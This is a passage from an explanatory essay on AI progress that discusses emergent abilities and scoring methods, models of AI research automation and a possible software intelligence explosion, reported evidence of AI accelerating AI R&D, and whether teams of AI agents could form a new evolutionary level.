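|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 42 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 8% | 46 | 1.5% |
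| 4 | 4% | 48 | 13% |
| 6 | 2% | 49 | 36% |
| 8 | 1% | 49.5 | 61% |

The error rate falls at the same pace throughout. Progress would seem to slow if we counted correct steps, even as the model went from failing almost every task to passing most of them in eight months. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 happened this way. Developers may also have found better methods once they had seen the test.

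Researchers had a similar dispute about earlier language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For instance, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

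Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. A model that answers 4,213 instead of 4,214 gets no credit if only an exact answer counts. When they gave partial credit, arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

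Later work suggests that the way tests are scored explains many, but not all, of the sudden gains. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, could predict some of these thresholds in advance. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

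AI development therefore has thresholds, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but crossing a threshold in one ability is a much smaller change than crossing one in intelligence as a whole. Developers can also foresee some thresholds by measuring an underlying quantity. The sudden effects are still real, even when a measure that gives partial credit shows gradual improvement. A computer program that is 98 per cent correct may not run at all, so the pass rate is what matters to many users.

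### When AI speeds up AI research

In evolution, some gains make further gains more likely, as when accumulated knowledge favoured better learners, but this feedback works through births and deaths. AI can work directly on the methods that produce its successors. Whether this accelerates AI progress depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

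Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, express the condition as a single number, *r*. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the speed of research. Then

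time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

The top of the fraction is how much more effort each doubling takes than the one before, and the 2 at the bottom is how much faster the AIs now supply it. If the first doubling takes a year, the formula gives these results:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 53 years |
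| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 6 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | about 2.5 years |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, a threshold like the one in the earlier population example. But crossing it does not by itself make progress fast. When *r* is 1.2, the thousandfold gain still takes more than half as long as it would without acceleration.

In another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. That range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. They also assumed that full automation would initially make research several times faster, which shortens every later doubling. They estimated a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that more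 than ten years would. These estimates depend heavily on judgement, because nobody had observed research done entirely by AI.

The fixed stock of chips may slow research more than the formula implies. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments to run. An AI that does the first half 100 times faster makes the whole project slightly less than twice as fast. The speedup would be larger if the AI also chose better experiments and so needed fewer of them.

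OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes something between these cases. The company believes its AI can do work that would take a skilled researcher a few days, if people define and direct it. Its researchers write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as coding and experimentation, because research has many potential bottlenecks, and people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

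The strongest evidence of feedback so far comes from Anthropic, where METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

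A doubled pace shows that AI now helps to improve AI, but it doesn't show that *r* is above 1. If better tools doubled the speed of research once, with no further gains, progress would continue at the new rate. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

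There is also some disagreement about whether the change at Anthropic was a jump or a burst. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its successors), points out that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that there was a single step up with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's internal models don't fit that history. Newly found fossils can likewise fill a gap that looked like a jump, though a company can supply the missing intermediates from its own records.

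dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the data also fit a combination of the two. On that reading, Mythos was a substantial jump, and progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. There are too few models to say which description is right.

### Teams of agents as a new level of organization

Developers can run many copies of a model as a team of agents, each with its own task. AI might undergo a major transition of its own if the agents in such a team became parts of a larger individual.

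Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see transitions as a way for AI to keep producing new knowledge. Competing agents can teach each other a great deal. A beginner that plays only a grandmaster never wins and gets no signal about what works, but two beginners can improve together. But in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, strong players eventually cycle through a small set of strategies, each beating the one before, and stop encountering anything new.

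When members are stuck like this, a larger unit could free them by controlling what they experience. For example, each member of a group may lose by cooperating alone, even if all would gain by cooperating together. A unit with enough control could present them all with the same choice, so that they switch together. Some AI systems already have a controller that decides which of several simpler programs to use. Such systems are difficult to train, because the controller can learn little until the programs are competent, and the programs can't learn what is useful until the controller uses them well.

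Biology also gives a reason to doubt that tighter integration would make AI collectives more inventive. After a major transition, the parts tend to become simpler. Mitochondria came to depend on genes in the nucleus, and ants and other insects with specialized castes evolved smaller brains. Clever parts may be more useful than simple ones, but they are harder to control. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think human culture has largely avoided this trade-off because people move freely between overlapping groups and have not merged into "discrete super-organisms".

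A team of AI agents is not an evolutionary individual by the biologists' test. If one agent plans a program, eight write it and one checks it, and all ten are copies of the same model, they may have as little reason for conflict as the cells of a body. But any of them could do other work outside the team, and the team does not reproduce. Developers make a second team by copying the model and its instructions again. They select models and team designs, and a team's experience is lost unless somebody saves it.

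A team would come much closer if its members were so specialized that none could function alone, and if developers copied the most successful teams whole, including whatever each member had learned. Differences between teams would then pass to their successors, and selection could act on those differences. It would matter little that people did the copying, since growers can select among seedless bananas, which also depend on people to reproduce. But developers would have to choose to build teams this way, and they may prefer general-purpose agents that they can move between teams.

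AI has a better claim to being a major transition under the other half of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's definition, a new way of passing on information. Parents can't pass everything they have learned to a child through genes or language, but copying a model's weights transmits all of its learning at once. Anyone who counts language as a major transition for this reason has reason to consider AI too, though Okasha would object that the criterion is too vague in both cases. Even then, the date of the innovation would be a poor guide to when its effects appear, because programmers could copy neural networks exactly for decades before any network had learned much that was useful.
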